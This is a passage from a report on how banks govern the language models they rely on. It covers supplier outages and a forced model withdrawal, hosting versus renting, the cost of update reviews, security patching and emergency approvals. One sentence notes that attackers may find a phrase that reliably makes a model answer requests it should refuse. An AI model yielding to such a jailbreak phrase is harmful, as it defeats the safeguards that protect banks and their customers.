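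Even a fixed version depends on the supplier's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude models give worse answers during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have protected a bank, since the faults were in the systems that ran the model.

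A government can also make a model unavailable. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. A contractual notice period would not have helped customers that relied on them.

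The hypothetical bank would have had about 32,000 hardship conversations in those 19 days, and would have needed about 50 extra staff to handle them at ten minutes each. It could instead keep a second model ready, but that model would have to pass the same gate in advance, with its own prompt. The American agencies' April guidance no longer explicitly calls for such contingency plans, though the need for them became clearer two months later.

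### Hosting or renting

A bank that hosts an open-weight model avoids several of these problems. A supplier can't retire a copy that the bank already has, although a change in the law or pressure from a supervisor could still make the bank stop using it. That risk is real for banks that start from Qwen, because American regulators have raised questions about Chinese technology.

Hosting also gives the bank more work. It has to repair security flaws in the serving software, maintain its own filters, replace ageing chips and test each of these changes. The model won't improve unless the bank retrains or replaces it. With a rented model, the supplier does much of this work, and the model is usually stronger.

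The better choice depends on what happens when an answer changes. For decisions that a bank must be able to reproduce, such as reasons for refusing credit, control over the whole system probably matters more than extra ability. For drafts that an employee checks anyway, a rented model with nightly test questions and a fallback should usually be enough. Running a supplier's commercial model on the bank's own machines, as HSBC's agreement with Mistral allows, is a compromise in which the bank decides when to update but still depends on the supplier to produce the updates.

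### Does control delay security fixes and better models?

Upstart's complaint applies even more to language models because developers release new ones so often. KPMG warns that traditional model-risk timelines can turn validation into a bottleneck. In *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, a Linux Foundation and FINOS report, Carter and Ellison (2026) call traditional frameworks structurally unequipped for the speed at which firms now deploy agents.

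A bank can estimate the harm from delaying updates. Suppose it has 50,000 conversations a month, and a good update would reduce the share with a wrong amount from 2% to 1%. Each month of review then leaves 500 more customers with a wrong amount. Suppose also that one update in ten is bad and would raise that share by one percentage point, and that review always catches it. If the bank reviews each of ten updates for a month, it delays nine good ones, which results in 4,500 more wrong amounts. Catching the bad update prevents 500 wrong amounts for every month it would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The review is therefore worthwhile only if the bad update would have gone unnoticed for more than nine months.

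If the review takes a week instead, the number of wrong answers it causes falls to about 1,125, and the review is worthwhile if a bad update would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about ten weeks. So the objection is a good reason to make reviews faster, by preparing test sets beforehand and approving ranges of change, but a weaker reason to drop them, especially for losses like missing disclosures, which a bank could easily overlook for a year. The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which they aren't.

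Security fixes are harder to fit into a fixed schedule, because attackers may use a known flaw within days. But the flaw is often in the serving software or a filter, which the bank can repair without accepting new weights. It can compare the old and repaired systems on the same questions in a few hours and finish the remaining tests after release. Sometimes it can switch off the vulnerable function in the meantime.

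Backpatching also helps. It adds a security fix to an older version of a program, so users don't have to accept all the other changes in the latest one. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, FINOS describes a project called OSERA through which firms share this work for open-source components. Backpatching would not help when the flaw is in the model itself, for instance if attackers discover a phrase that reliably gets it to answer requests it should refuse. A filter may block the phrase for a while, but the bank will probably have to retrain or replace the model.

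Developers under pressure may abuse an emergency procedure by describing an ordinary update as urgent. A bank could make each emergency approval expire after two weeks unless the remaining tests are complete, and have someone outside the development team count how often developers use the procedure.
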